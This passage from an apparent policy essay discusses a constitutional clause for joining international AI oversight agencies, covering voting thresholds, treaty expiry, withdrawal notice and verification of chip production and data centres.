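The list of powers in the third paragraph follows the Constitutional Court's reasoning in Frontini and would have much the same effect as Denmark's limits on transfers.

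The fourth paragraph requires a larger majority for the powers that affect firms most, which avoids disputes like Norway's over which transfers are minor. But just over a third of the members could block Agency B, and a country with a divided parliament might prefer to add a referendum, as Denmark does. The words "promptly" and "all the evidence" in the fifth paragraph would protect a company in the Milan firm's position.

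Expiry is harder to draft. Finke looked at a range of arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover withdrawal by a single state. For an agreement limiting AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide when development could safely go further. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the notice period would give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

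Finke also warns that AI developers could prepare for a fixed end date and lobby governments not to renew. A parliamentary vote every ten years would create some of the same risk, but it would give voters a regular say that Italians never had over the European treaties. The clause requires the government to give notice because the treaty would still bind the country internationally if Parliament's approval lapsed. Renewal needs only a majority of all members, so the minority that failed to block Agency B at the start could not force the country out later.

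### Would the clause change anything?

Most countries that might adopt the clause have no frontier developer, so inspectors would have little to inspect there. Most frontier developers are in the United States, where President Trump brought AI executives together in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The clause would also remove a constitutional obstacle that does not appear to have kept any government out of an AI agency so far.

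This objection is largely right about Agency B. Without the United States and China, the agency would have few training runs to license, and other developers could move theirs to a country outside the treaty.

It is less convincing against Agency A. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments that decided to restrain AI development would have to track chip production so that new chips went only to monitored data centres, and monitor even small clusters that could run catastrophically dangerous models. Each country would apply these rules at home and let others verify that it did. A country that refused would be an obvious place to hide a cluster, even if it had no AI company of its own.

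Some of these countries also control equipment that the developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands signed the September call, and its constitution already lets treaties give legislative, executive and judicial powers to international institutions.

Adopting a clause early could also save time. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year. A country that first had to amend its constitution could easily miss that deadline. If a serious accident changed minds in Washington and Beijing, a treaty might follow quickly, and countries that could join at once would have a better chance to influence its terms.
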